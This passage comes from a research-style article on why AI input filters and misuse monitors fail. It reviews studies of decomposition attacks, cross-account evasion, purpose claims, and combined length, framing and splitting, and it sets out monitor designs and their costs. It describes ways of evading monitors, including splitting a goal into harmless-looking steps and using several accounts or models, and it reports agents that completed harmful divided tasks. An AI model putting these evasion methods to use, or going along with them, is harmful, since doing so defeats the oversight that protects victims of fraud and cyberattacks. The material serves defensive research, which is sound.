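If *p* is 17%, as in the earlier example, answering is worthwhile when the damage is less than 5 times the benefit. If *p* is 1%, the limit rises to 100 times. So the claimed purpose matters a lot for moderate risks, and ignoring it would deny many honest users a useful answer. For a catastrophic risk, the damage could be far more than 100 times the benefit, so the claim makes no difference. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, whatever reason the user gave. In both cases, *p* has to account for harmful users who have learned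 which claims work.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models handle such requests. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. They collected answers from 20 models and had another model grade the answers for safety. The test therefore measures the models' answers, not how input classifiers label the prompts.

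On average, the models gave safe answers to all five wordings of an ambiguous request in 53.2% of the sets of paraphrases, and unsafe answers to all five in 21.4%. In the other 25.4%, the safety of the answer changed with the wording, although the paraphrases kept the meaning and the ambiguity. A system that responded only to the information requested would do this less often. The exact rates are uncertain because the grader was less reliable on ambiguous prompts. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 points, while one human annotator's scores differed from the others' by 0.56.

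Keeping an answer general didn't make it safe either. When the models stayed on the risky topic but gave only high-level information, the grader judged 58.1% of the answers unsafe, slightly more than the 52.1% for direct answers. Uppaal and colleagues explain that even a general answer can reveal how something works or where it is weak. When the models first turned the request into a safer task and answered that in concrete terms, only 18.7% of the answers were judged unsafe. The models chose which approach to take, so the requests in each group may have differed in difficulty.

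Uppaal and colleagues then showed each model the ambiguous prompts it had answered unsafely, without its answers, and asked whether each prompt called for a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. In some cases the model chose a full answer, so it had not recognised the risk. In others, most noticeably with GPT-5.4, it chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had earlier answered the same prompt unsafely. A separate classifier might prevent some failures of this second kind, since the model could recognise the risk when it only had to classify the prompt.

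## Why do harmless-looking steps pass when the whole is harmful?

A request set in a story still contains the harmful goal, even when the story disguises it. But if a user divides the goal into steps and sends them one at a time, each message may leave it out. A classifier that reads each message separately then can't detect the goal, however well its developers train it. It has to identify which messages are related and judge them together.

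### Harmful only in combination

Decomposition is the division of a harmful goal into steps that each look harmless alone. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it formally. If *h* is the harmful goal, *q*₁ to *q*ₖ are the requests, and ⊨ means "is enough to achieve", two conditions must hold:

*q*₁ ∪ *q*₂ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*

*q*ᵢ ⊭ *h*, for every *i*

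The requests achieve the goal only in combination. Under this definition, a step can still be harmful in some smaller way, but in the hardest cases every step is something ordinary users also ask for.

Suppose a harmful goal requires three pieces of help, A, B and C, and that each also comes up in ordinary work. In one month, a service receives 3,000 ordinary requests for each piece, and ten other users ask for all three. A classifier labels all 9,030 requests "harmless", so the ten users combine the answers and achieve their goal. Every label is still correct, because no request is harmful alone. The classifier's false positive rate is zero, and its recall is undefined because there are no harmful requests to catch.

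The service could stop the ten harmful users by refusing every request for A, but it would also refuse 3,000 honest requests, or 300 for each harmful goal it prevented. Tracking what each user has asked for would work much better. If only five ordinary users need all three pieces, refusing the third piece to anyone who already has the other two stops all ten harmful users and wrongly refuses only five people. This works only if few ordinary users need all three pieces and the service can tell which requests come from the same person.

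### Checking the steps one at a time

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested how AI agents respond to divided tasks. Their collection, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks for agents that can use workplace software such as databases, messaging and file storage. Many of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. The tasks divide into three to nine subtasks each, six on average.

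The researchers checked that the subtasks looked harmless by giving them to three guard models without the overall task or the neighbouring subtasks. The share labelled harmless was 97.3% for Llama Guard 4, 97.0% for Granite Guardian 4.1 and 96.5% for Qwen3Guard. In a sample of 150 subtasks, human judgements agreed with the guards' labels 95% to 99% of the time, so the guards were nearly always right about the subtasks as single messages.

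Even so, if the guards flagged 3% of subtasks at random, they would flag at least one step in about 17% of six-step tasks. The researchers didn't report how often the guards flag similar ordinary office work, so these flags may not mean the guards detected anything harmful.

The researchers then gave each task to seven agents twice, first as a single request and then as separate subtasks. They counted a divided task as refused if the agent refused any part of it.

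| Agents | Result | Whole task | Divided task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the seven | Refused | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Six of the seven | Fully completed | at most 2.8% | 43–68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Refused | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Fully completed | 16% | 32% |

When agents failed to complete a divided task, it was usually because they made a mistake in using the software. Refusals accounted for only 3% to 32% of these failures, depending on the agent. A small model with its refusal training removed attempted every undivided task but fully completed none, so the tasks required a capable agent.

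Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation after each subtask to imitate a user who sends the steps from different accounts. The agents could see changes that earlier steps had made to files and databases, but not the earlier requests. An agent that remembered the whole conversation might have refused more often.

The parts of a divided request are also harder to recognise individually than jailbreaks. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker models usually got wrong. Llama-3-8B's activations for jailbreak prompts were close to those for the refused questions, while its activations for most parts of divided requests were close to those for harmless requests.

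Dividing the requests didn't remove every warning sign, however. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the divided requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, far below the rates at which the DecompBench agents accepted subtasks. The subject may explain much of the difference, because even a single question about dangerous biology can look more suspicious than a database query.

### Judging the messages together

A sequential monitor judges each new message together with the earlier ones. Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed this defence in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), which also introduced DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks divided into harmless-looking requests. Pramod and colleagues reused the data and the monitors' instructions. They explain that after each user message, a language model reads all the user's messages so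 far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful purpose. In one version, the model lists up to five guesses about the user's goal, estimates how likely each is to be harmful, and uses the highest estimate as the score.

The DecomposedHarm study found that sequential monitors detected divided tasks better than monitors without a history, and that even cheap language models worked well as sequential monitors. Detection got worse when unrelated harmless requests came between the steps.

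Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, used DecomposedHarm to build a larger test of about 6,200 traces, records of everything that a user, an agent and its tools send one another. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of user requests. Gemma 4, a language model, wrote the agent's messages and the tools' output. The harmful sequences had three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. Other traces covered prompt injection or ended with the agent refusing.

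The table shows how four monitors, all running on Gemma 4, performed on the divided tasks when they could flag at most 10% of harmless traces. In the last two columns, a monitor gets credit only if its first flag comes in the useful period between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. The third column uses the threshold that gave the best result on the test traces, and the fourth uses a threshold chosen beforehand on separate harmless traces.

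| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful traces flagged | First flag at a useful time, best threshold | First flag at a useful time, threshold chosen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, judged for harmful action | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| The full history, judged for the user's overall intent | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The full history, judged for harm in the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 21% |
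| Quotations selected from the history | 93% | 50% | 38% |

The first two monitors differ in both what they judge and how much they read. The third judges the same thing as the first but reads the full history, and it caught 94%, so most of the improvement came from the history. On nine language models, the monitor that judged overall intent from the full history caught more than the one that read only the current message, by margins ranging from 7 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Luna to 60 with Mistral Small 3.2.

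A monitor without any history caught 78% of divided tasks because many of them had harmful parts. The monitor read the agent's actions as well as the user's requests, and in 1,059 of the 1,164 harmful traces (the original 582 plus a second version of each), the agent took some plainly harmful action on the way to the final goal. If every step had been harmless, the monitor should have flagged harmful traces about as often as harmless ones, which was at most 10% of the time. A task built entirely from ordinary steps would therefore be harder to catch.

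In the second version of each trace, Pramod and colleagues inserted an unrelated, harmless request into about half of the gaps between steps. Recall fell by only 1 to 5 points for every monitor that could meet the 10% limit. But a typical seven-step task gained only about three unrelated requests, so the steps still made up 70% of the user's messages. In the *LongGuard* tests, by contrast, guard models had to find one passage in up to 32,768 words. The small loss in the Oxford test therefore doesn't mean that a monitor could connect steps separated by hundreds of other messages.

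A 10% false positive rate is also far too high for automatic refusals. Pramod and colleagues tried a limit of 2% for the first three monitors on two threats, division and prompt injection. In five of the six combinations, they found no usable threshold, because the scores ran only from 1 to 10 and too many harmless traces received the top score.

Reading the whole history is expensive as well. If a conversation has *N* messages of equal length and the monitor rereads everything each time one arrives, it processes

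(*N* + 1) / 2

times as much text as a monitor that reads each message once. For a conversation of 72 messages, that is 36.5 times as much. A developer can reduce the cost by running the monitor less often or by replacing old messages with a summary, though a summary may omit the detail that later turns out to matter.

### Flagging at the right time

A flag can come too late, because some of an agent's actions, such as sending stolen data to someone, can't be undone. In one of the Oxford traces, with messages numbered 0 to 71, the agent first commits to something harmful at message 25 and completes the user's goal at message 68. A first flag between those two messages counts as timely.

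The best monitor flagged only about half of the harmful traces within the useful period, and 38% when the researchers chose the threshold beforehand. Nearly all the badly timed flags were too early. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and judged that 18 concerned preparation for harm, such as drafting a deceptive message, which their labelling rules had excluded from the useful period. They judged that two more concerned steps that were already harmful, so the labels were late, and that one had no basis.

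So the 50% figure understates how many tasks the monitor could have prevented. An early flag still stops the task, and the limit on false positives already accounts for needless flags in harmless conversations. The timing measure better shows whether the monitor had good grounds for its flag, which matters if a person has to review the case. But it also penalises some monitors on a technicality. The monitor that judged overall intent often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful commitment, one message too early to count. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its best result rose from 17% to 41%.

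Monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent had refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the beginnings of harmful traces and replaced the agent's first harmful commitment with a refusal. The monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations on most models. They had flagged something earlier in the conversation and almost never flagged the refusal itself. The monitor that judged overall intent flagged 82% to 99% of the conversations on the nine models where it had a usable threshold. It usually gave the refusal a very high score, apparently because refusing to help with fraud confirms that the conversation is about fraud.

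Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. That is the right standard for a monitor meant only to stop harmful actions. A company that wants to identify dangerous users might prefer to keep the flags, since every user in these conversations had a harmful goal. But some of the flags came when there was little evidence of that goal, and the same monitor might flag an honest user at a similar point.

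### Steps that no single history contains

A sequential monitor can only connect the messages in the history it receives. A user can spread the steps over several conversations, accounts or companies' models, and attackers have already divided their work between accounts.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave an early demonstration with different models. They tested a capable model with strict safety training and a weaker, more permissive one, separately and together. One task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, Llama 2 70B alone succeeded at most about 3% of the time, and the two together succeeded 43% of the time.

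That was the largest improvement in the test. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. The models are now old, and the researchers used GPT-4 to judge success, but the main point doesn't depend on the exact rates. The stronger model did only harmless work, so its safeguards could have worked perfectly without preventing the harm. The stronger model's developer had no record of what the weaker model did with the answers.

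The same problem exists within one company if it can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. Suppose three accounts send requests for A, B and C. They could belong to three strangers, each with an ordinary task, or to one person who will combine the answers. The company receives the same messages in both cases, so any filter that relies only on them must make the same decisions. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical proof of this limit.

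Sun and colleagues tested how much this matters using 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table gives results from their main evaluation, in which the attacker had one attempt at each step.

| Defence | Harmful tasks completed | Harmless requests for the same code blocked |
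|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic defence within the limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect recognition of each step, counted over all users together | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect recognition of each step, counted separately for each account | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect recognition, and knowledge of who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last three defences are idealised, and they differ only in how they group requests. Counting over all users stops every harmful task but wrongly treats unrelated users as if they were working together. Counting by account avoids this mistake but misses anyone who uses a new account for each step. Only the last defence uses the information needed to group requests correctly, which no real company has.

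Sun and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by including many honest users who wanted the same code. In another set of tasks, they included only one honest request of this kind for each harmful one. A single attempt then succeeded 40% of the time against the best defence that met the limits, and the rate rose to 84% when attackers could try each step up to five times.

Recognising a harmful combination is also difficult, even when the related requests have already been grouped. Sun and colleagues gave a language model small sets of related requests and asked whether each set completed a harmful task. The model ranked a set that completed a harmful task above one that didn't only 76% of the time. To catch every harmful set, it would have had to flag 48% of the others.

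### Looking for patterns across accounts

People who work towards the same goal from several accounts may leave similar traces in each. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for these similarities. It scores each conversation separately, as an ordinary monitor would, then uses an embedding to group it with similar conversations from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model checks the most suspicious conversations together to see whether they belong to one attack. This happens rarely, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

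The researchers hid divided cyberattacks in simulated traffic with 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. Their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. To catch 85%, their monitor had to interrupt 4.3% of harmless conversations and the ordinary one 9.0%.

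This is an improvement, but Brown and colleagues acknowledge it doesn't solve the problem. The monitor did better when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by only ten to one, and on a large service the ratio would probably be far higher than 100 to one.

When Sun and colleagues adapted this design for their own test, it stopped nothing within their limits on false positives. The difference in traffic probably explains much of this. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web tasks, so the parts of an attack could stand out because they resembled each other and nothing else. In Sun and colleagues' test, thousands of honest users asked for the same pieces of code as the attackers, so similarity couldn't separate the two groups. Looking for patterns across accounts should therefore work less well the more common an attack's steps are in ordinary work.

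### The privacy cost of linking

Linking more requests is more intrusive because it means collecting and examining more information about users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as surveillance of users' interactions, and warn that false positives can send innocent conversations to human reviewers.

A monitor that reads one conversation uses only what the user has just sent. To connect conversations held on different days, the company has to keep old ones, or at least summaries of them, under a stable account. The defence that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues proposed in 2025 stores a user's past questions and the model's answers for this purpose. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and family disputes, so these records would be sensitive, and valuable to a thief, even if the company used them only for safety.

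Several people may share one account. Suppose 200 employees use a company account, and each has a 1% chance of asking for A in a given week, and the same chance of asking for B and for C. If the requests are independent, the chance that a given employee asks for all three is one in a million, but the chance that the account receives all three is (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)³, or about 65%. A monitor that treats the account as one user would find a complete set in most weeks, almost always by mistakenly combining requests from different employees.

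To compare accounts, the 2026 monitor stores an embedding of every conversation, and its language model may process several strangers' conversations together before it accepts or refuses a request. A false positive rate of 1.47% across 27,200 harmless conversations means that about 400 included a wrongful refusal, and some of these refusals could depend partly on what other people had written.

A company could instead make it harder for one person to hold many accounts. Sun and colleagues suggest payment, more reliable identification and privacy-preserving credentials, which can let people prove something about themselves without revealing who they are. They note that stronger identification reduces both access and privacy. A payment requirement excludes people who can't afford it, and an identity check may deter patients, whistleblowers and others with a legitimate reason to stay anonymous.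 Credentials that hide a person's name could reduce the loss of privacy, but somebody still has to issue them and decide who qualifies.

None of these measures would reveal steps completed with another company's model. To connect those steps, companies would have to share user records, which would expose each person's activity to more organisations. Even then, the records would omit steps completed with a model running on the user's own computer, as Llama 2 and the other weak models that Jones and colleagues tested can.

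## What happens when length, framing and splitting occur together?

One harmful request can be surrounded by long text, set in a story and divided into steps. A classifier that handles each of these changes alone may fail when two occur together, because each one moves the request's score closer to the threshold. The remedies are also hard to combine, because reading text in short pieces conflicts with reading the whole conversation.

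### A toy model of combined effects

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmful request has evidence of harm that scores 4, and a classifier flags any message that scores above 1.5. A harmless-looking frame subtracts 2 from the score, long surrounding text halves it, and splitting the request into two equal steps leaves half the evidence in each message.

| Changes to the request | Calculation | Score of each message | Verdict |
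|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | Flagged |
| Frame | 4 − 2 | 2 | Flagged |
| Long text | 4 / 2 | 2 | Flagged |
| Two steps | 4 / 2 | 2 | Flagged |
| Frame and long text | (4 − 2) / 2 | 1 | Missed |
| Frame and two steps | 4 / 2 − 2 | 0 | Missed |
| Long text and two steps | (4 / 2) / 2 | 1 | Missed |
| All three | (4 / 2 − 2) / 2 | 0 | Missed |

A developer who tested the three changes one at a time would report 100% recall on every test, even though the classifier misses every combination of them. The tests record only the verdict, so they don't show that each change cuts the margin above the threshold from 2.5 to 0.5.

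Real scores vary from one request to the next, which makes the failure less abrupt. In the bell-curve model from the first section, a classifier with a 5% false positive rate catches 98% of harmful requests. A change that lowers their scores by one standard deviation reduces the share caught to 83%, a loss of 15 points. Two such changes reduce it to 49%, not the 68% that would remain if the losses added up, because the first change moves many scores close to the threshold and the second pushes them below it.

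Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction. For two changes A and B, it is

misses with both − misses with A − misses with B + misses with neither

In the bell-curve example, the interaction is 51 − 17 − 17 + 2, or 19 percentage points. A negative interaction would mean that the two changes together do less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test of role-play prompts on four language models. Two components of the prompts together raised harmful compliance by 35.0 points more than the sum of their separate effects. When the prompt also gave the model a persona, the same two components raised it by 9.2 points less than the sum. Both estimates are very uncertain because some answers were hard to label. If every doubtful label could be wrong, either combined effect could be larger or smaller than the sum.

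Firmer evidence suggests that a good result on separate requests may not last through a conversation. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested whether three AI agents that operate software through its screen could be persuaded to take harmful actions. With a guardrail in place, attempts succeeded about 20 percentage points more often in chains of four messages than as independent requests. Attempts on Claude succeeded 44.2% of the time in chains with the guardrail, compared with 33.7% for single requests without it.

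### Two remedies that conflict

Reading text in short pieces reduces dilution but produces more false positives. It also removes the context that reveals a frame or a divided goal. A sequential monitor restores that context, but the earlier messages can dilute the evidence again.

Suppose a user divides the +4 request into four steps that score 1 each, and the threshold is still 1.5. A classifier that reads one message at a time misses all four steps, while one that reads the whole history gives them a total score of 4 if the history contains nothing else. If harmless messages dilute that score in proportion to their length, the second classifier also misses the request once the steps make up less than 37.5% of the text.

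Splitting fiction into short pieces may cause the opposite error: a classifier that reads only one page of a crime novel may flag a character's threatening letter as a real threat. Reading the page alone stops a story from disguising a harmful request, but it also removes the evidence that an honest novelist's request is harmless.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* using GradSafe, an existing detector. It calculates a gradient, which describes how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect the model's tendency to begin an answer by agreeing. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe compares a text's gradient with the average for known harmful prompts.

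The researchers applied GradSafe to groups of one to seven consecutive user messages and kept the highest score in each conversation. They also scored all the user's messages together. Their main test compared 537 human-written attacks spread over several messages with 2,000 real conversations that had similar numbers of messages. The table shows how often a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Guessing would give 50%.

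| Attacks and model | One message at a time | Three at a time | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 73.8% |
| Same test, conversations of seven or more messages | 86.2% | 83.7% | 74.1% |
| Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 | 56.1% | 57.3% | 59.1% |
| Gradual automated attacks, Llama 3.1 | 50.2% | 30.5% | 31.6% |

On Llama 3.1, the detector worked best when it read one message at a time, even in long conversations. With a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary conversations, it caught 50.8% of the attacks this way and 32.0% when it read the whole history. Many of these attacks probably had at least one message close to the harmful goal, and adding the other messages made it harder to detect. The order reversed on Qwen2.5, but every result there was close to guessing.

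Neither remedy worked on the gradual attacks, which build up context over several mild questions. The detector did no better than guessing when it read one message at a time, and when it read more, it ranked these attacks below ordinary conversations. Sheta and colleagues point out that the questions were neutral and formal, and that the harmful content usually appeared in the model's answers. This detector doesn't read those answers, so no choice of window can recover the evidence in them.

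The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested, by contrast, did better with the full history. But they were language models instructed to look for harm across messages, and the steps made up most of each conversation. GradSafe turns all the text it receives into one gradient, so harmless messages can obscure a harmful one. The right amount of context therefore seems to depend on whether the detector can relate messages to each other and how much unrelated text separates them.

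One compromise is to shorten the conversation before classifying it. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) trained guard models on compressed conversations. The best version detected 93.8% of attacks in a public collection of multi-message jailbreaks, and read an average of 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231. The guard can then judge the messages together, with much less text diluting the signs of an attack, provided that the compression preserves the important details. The detection rate doesn't measure how many harmless conversations the guard would flag.

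Another compromise is to carry forward a few measurements from each message. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a network of about 52,000 parameters that does this. The measurements include how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether the model has begun to refuse less often. The network performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds of attack. When trained on four kinds and tested on a fifth, it ranked a harmful conversation as riskier than a harmless one only about 65% of the time on average.

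### Length combined with framing or division

Chen and colleagues tested whether the kind of surrounding text affects how well guard models detect a harmful passage. For 800 of their labelled samples, they replaced the surrounding English Wikipedia text with real chatbot conversations, computer code or Chinese Wikipedia. The table gives the average recall of six guard models.

| Surrounding text | 256 words | 2,048 words | 32,768 words |
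|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Chinese | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |
| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |

Recall was lowest in conversation at all three lengths. But the gap between conversation and code was already 15 points at 256 words and grew only to about 22, so most of it came from the kind of text rather than from how the kind of text interacted with length. The growth could also be chance, because the percentages are consistent with only 50 harmful samples at each length, which the six guards each judged once.

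The conversations had nothing to do with the harmful samples, so they weren't frames in the earlier sense. In their main test, Chen and colleagues also compared random Wikipedia text with text on the same subject as the sample. The guards' recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with the related text, depending on length. The researchers suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the risky subject, so a matching context doesn't necessarily hide harm better than an unrelated one.

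Role-play and length can offset each other. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models the personas of fictional characters and asked them test questions at different points in conversations of more than 100 rounds. At the start, models with personas answered more unsafe questions than the same models without them. As the conversations went on, the models stayed in character less and refused more unsafe questions, until they behaved much like the models without personas. A long conversation may weaken an instruction to play a role in the same way that it weakens a harmful request.

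*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that division and length worsened each other's effects in many of the 15 models it tested. The researchers gave the models 100 harmful requests, both whole and divided in three ways, with up to 64,000 tokens of background text. All the parts of a divided request arrived in one prompt. The researchers counted an answer as safe unless it fully met the harmful request.

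| Model and form of request | Safe answers, no added text | Safe answers, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models, whole | 100% | 95% |
| Average of 15 models, hardest divided form | 52% | 40% |
| GPT-oss-20b, whole | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-oss-20b, hardest divided form | 86% | 40% |

GPT-oss-20b lost 1 point from length alone and 14 from division alone, but 60 when the two were combined. This closely resembles the toy model, since adding the separate losses would have predicted a loss of about 15 points. Averaged over all 15 models, however, the combined loss was 60 points, only 7 more than the sum of the separate losses. A few models handled divided requests more safely when text was added. Qwen3-Next gave safe answers to 29% of the hardest divided requests without added text and 64% with 64,000 tokens.

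When Fu and colleagues divided harmless tasks in the same ways, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of them correctly at every length, so difficulty in combining the parts doesn't explain the failures on harmful requests. The model could work out the goal but often failed to treat a harmful goal as harmful. More reasoning helped the larger GPT-oss-120b. At 64,000 tokens, it gave safe answers to 12% of divided requests with low reasoning effort and 63% with high effort.

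Extra safety training raised a smaller model's share of safe answers to divided requests from 34% to 82%, but it also made the model refuse 41.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 1.6%.

The persona and division experiments measured the models' own answers, so a separate classifier might behave differently. No published experiment appears to vary length, framing and division together. Mishra and colleagues' benchmark includes divided requests, personas and long harmless distractions, but as separate kinds of attack.

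### An experiment that would separate the effects

To test this, researchers could take a set of harmful requests and write eight versions of each, one for every combination of short or long, plain or framed, and whole or divided. They would also need eight versions of a closely matched harmless request, to reveal whether a classifier was flagging everything long or fictional. They would choose one threshold beforehand and use it for every version.

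A test would have to change length, framing or splitting without altering the other two. Framing adds words and splitting adds messages, so the versions being compared would need the same amount of neutral text and the same number of messages. Mishra and colleagues found such a mismatch in CoSafe, a public collection of conversations. In the version they used, every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had only one, so a program that only counted messages could separate them perfectly.

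The researchers would also have to check that the framed and divided versions could still produce the harmful result. They should record the classifier's scores as well as its verdicts, because a score moving toward the decision threshold can be an early sign of failure, before any verdict changes. They should also record the classifier's verdict separately from the model's answer, so they can tell which safeguard failed.

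Interactions take many examples to measure because they combine the errors of four results. If recall is around 50% and each version has *n* independent requests, the 95% margin of error for an interaction is about

1.96 / √*n*

With 100 requests per version, the margin of error is 20 percentage points, as large as the interaction in the bell-curve example. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 1,540 requests per version. Using the same requests in every version should reduce the number needed, because differences between requests would partly cancel out.

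The number of tests grows quickly when each change has more than two settings. Four lengths, four frames and three degrees of division make 48 combinations. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a standard way to reduce this number, called combinatorial interaction testing, which uses a small set of tests that includes every pair of settings. Here, 16 tests would be enough. The method relies on the assumption that most failures require only a few changes at once, so it could miss a failure that requires a particular combination of all three. It is also better for finding failures than for measuring the size of each interaction.

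### Evidence from real misuse

People who misuse AI models combine these changes. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, a security research group, described prompt logs and other files that criminals and other users had left behind while working with AI coding tools. Users mostly just said that they had permission, owned the equipment or were taking part in a security competition. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Some users divided risky work across sessions and files, and at least one stored a claim of permission in the assistant's memory so that it applied to every later session.

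One operator repeatedly described the work as a competition, although the targets appeared to be live services. This happened during two unusually long sessions, in which the assistant took more than 4,200 actions. In another case, operators divided their campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents, described the tasks in neutral language, and gave no agent the full objective. The records can't show how much length, framing or division contributed, because nobody repeated the requests without these features.

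Anthropic found a similar combination in an espionage campaign that it detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators claimed to be doing defensive testing for legitimate security firms. Their software divided the attacks into small technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The campaign's sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it, which supports looking for patterns over time, but some intrusions had already succeeded.

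Records like these are weak evidence of how often a method works. The criminals had exposed their logs by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, so careless users may be over-represented. Successful users probably are too, since someone whose requests fail at once leaves fewer records. The logs do include some failures, in which models refused or required proof of permission, and one user then switched to a model without such restrictions. But the total number of attempts is unknown, so 50 successful claims of permission, for example, could come from 60 attempts or from 60,000.

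The records also don't show which safeguard failed. When an assistant carries out a harmful request, a separate classifier may have missed it, the model's training may have failed, or the service may have had no classifier. Anthropic describes how the operators persuaded Claude, which points to a failure in the model's training, but the company also improved its cyber classifiers after the campaign.

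Controlled tests can supply the missing rates, at least for claims of purpose. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested 50 cybersecurity tasks with four claimed purposes: coursework, defensive work, testing for a client and research on AI models. Three of the five models barely changed. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of the risky requests without a claim, but only 20.8% to 50.6% with one, depending on the claim. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but adding a claim reduced the share of legitimate requests it answered from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%.

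## Could any input filter avoid these failures?

No filter can judge every possible text correctly, and computer scientists have proved versions of this in several ways. But these proofs don't show how often a particular filter makes mistakes, or how hard it is for a user to find one. Some of the failures described so far are unavoidable for a filter that reads only a prompt, while others come from choices that developers can change.

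### Judging what a program does

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule a filter might enforce. A syntactic rule concerns the form of a text, such as whether it contains a listed word. A semantic rule concerns what the text means or does, such as whether code is malicious. Their first argument against perfect semantic filters uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs.

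The theorem builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a perfect tester existed, someone could write a program that ran the tester on its own code and then did the opposite of what the tester predicted, so the tester would be wrong.

Rice's theorem extends this to almost anything a program might do. Suppose a filter could always identify programs that break a rule against ever printing the word "bread". To find out whether a program X ever stops, someone could write a new program that runs X silently and then prints "bread". The new program prints the word only if X stops, so the filter would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any rule about behaviour that some programs break and others don't.

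Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can always recognise harmful prompts or answers, because both can contain programs. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to reach a similar conclusion about prompts.

Rice's theorem assumes that programs can have any length and use unlimited time and memory. Under the theorem, a filter fails if it misjudges even one program, including one that nobody would ever write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but they point to virus detection as evidence that judging programs is very hard in practice too.

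*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. A filter can therefore enforce a word list perfectly, although the list is a poor guide to harm. No algorithm can decide every case for a rule about what programs eventually do. Every filter for such a rule misjudges infinitely many texts, and any filter that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

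Limiting the input's length removes this obstacle in principle, because the number of possible texts is then finite and a table could list the right verdict for each. But with a limit of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts, so nobody could write the table. A much shorter program might give the same verdicts, but Amer and colleagues prove that no general method can produce the right filter for every length limit.

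### Rewriting a text so that the recipient can restore it

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument applies even to short texts. It starts from the principle that a reversible rewriting of a harmful text is as harmful to release as the original, provided the recipient knows how to reverse it. They also assume that the model can apply any rewriting rule the user specifies, and that the filter doesn't know which rules the user knows.

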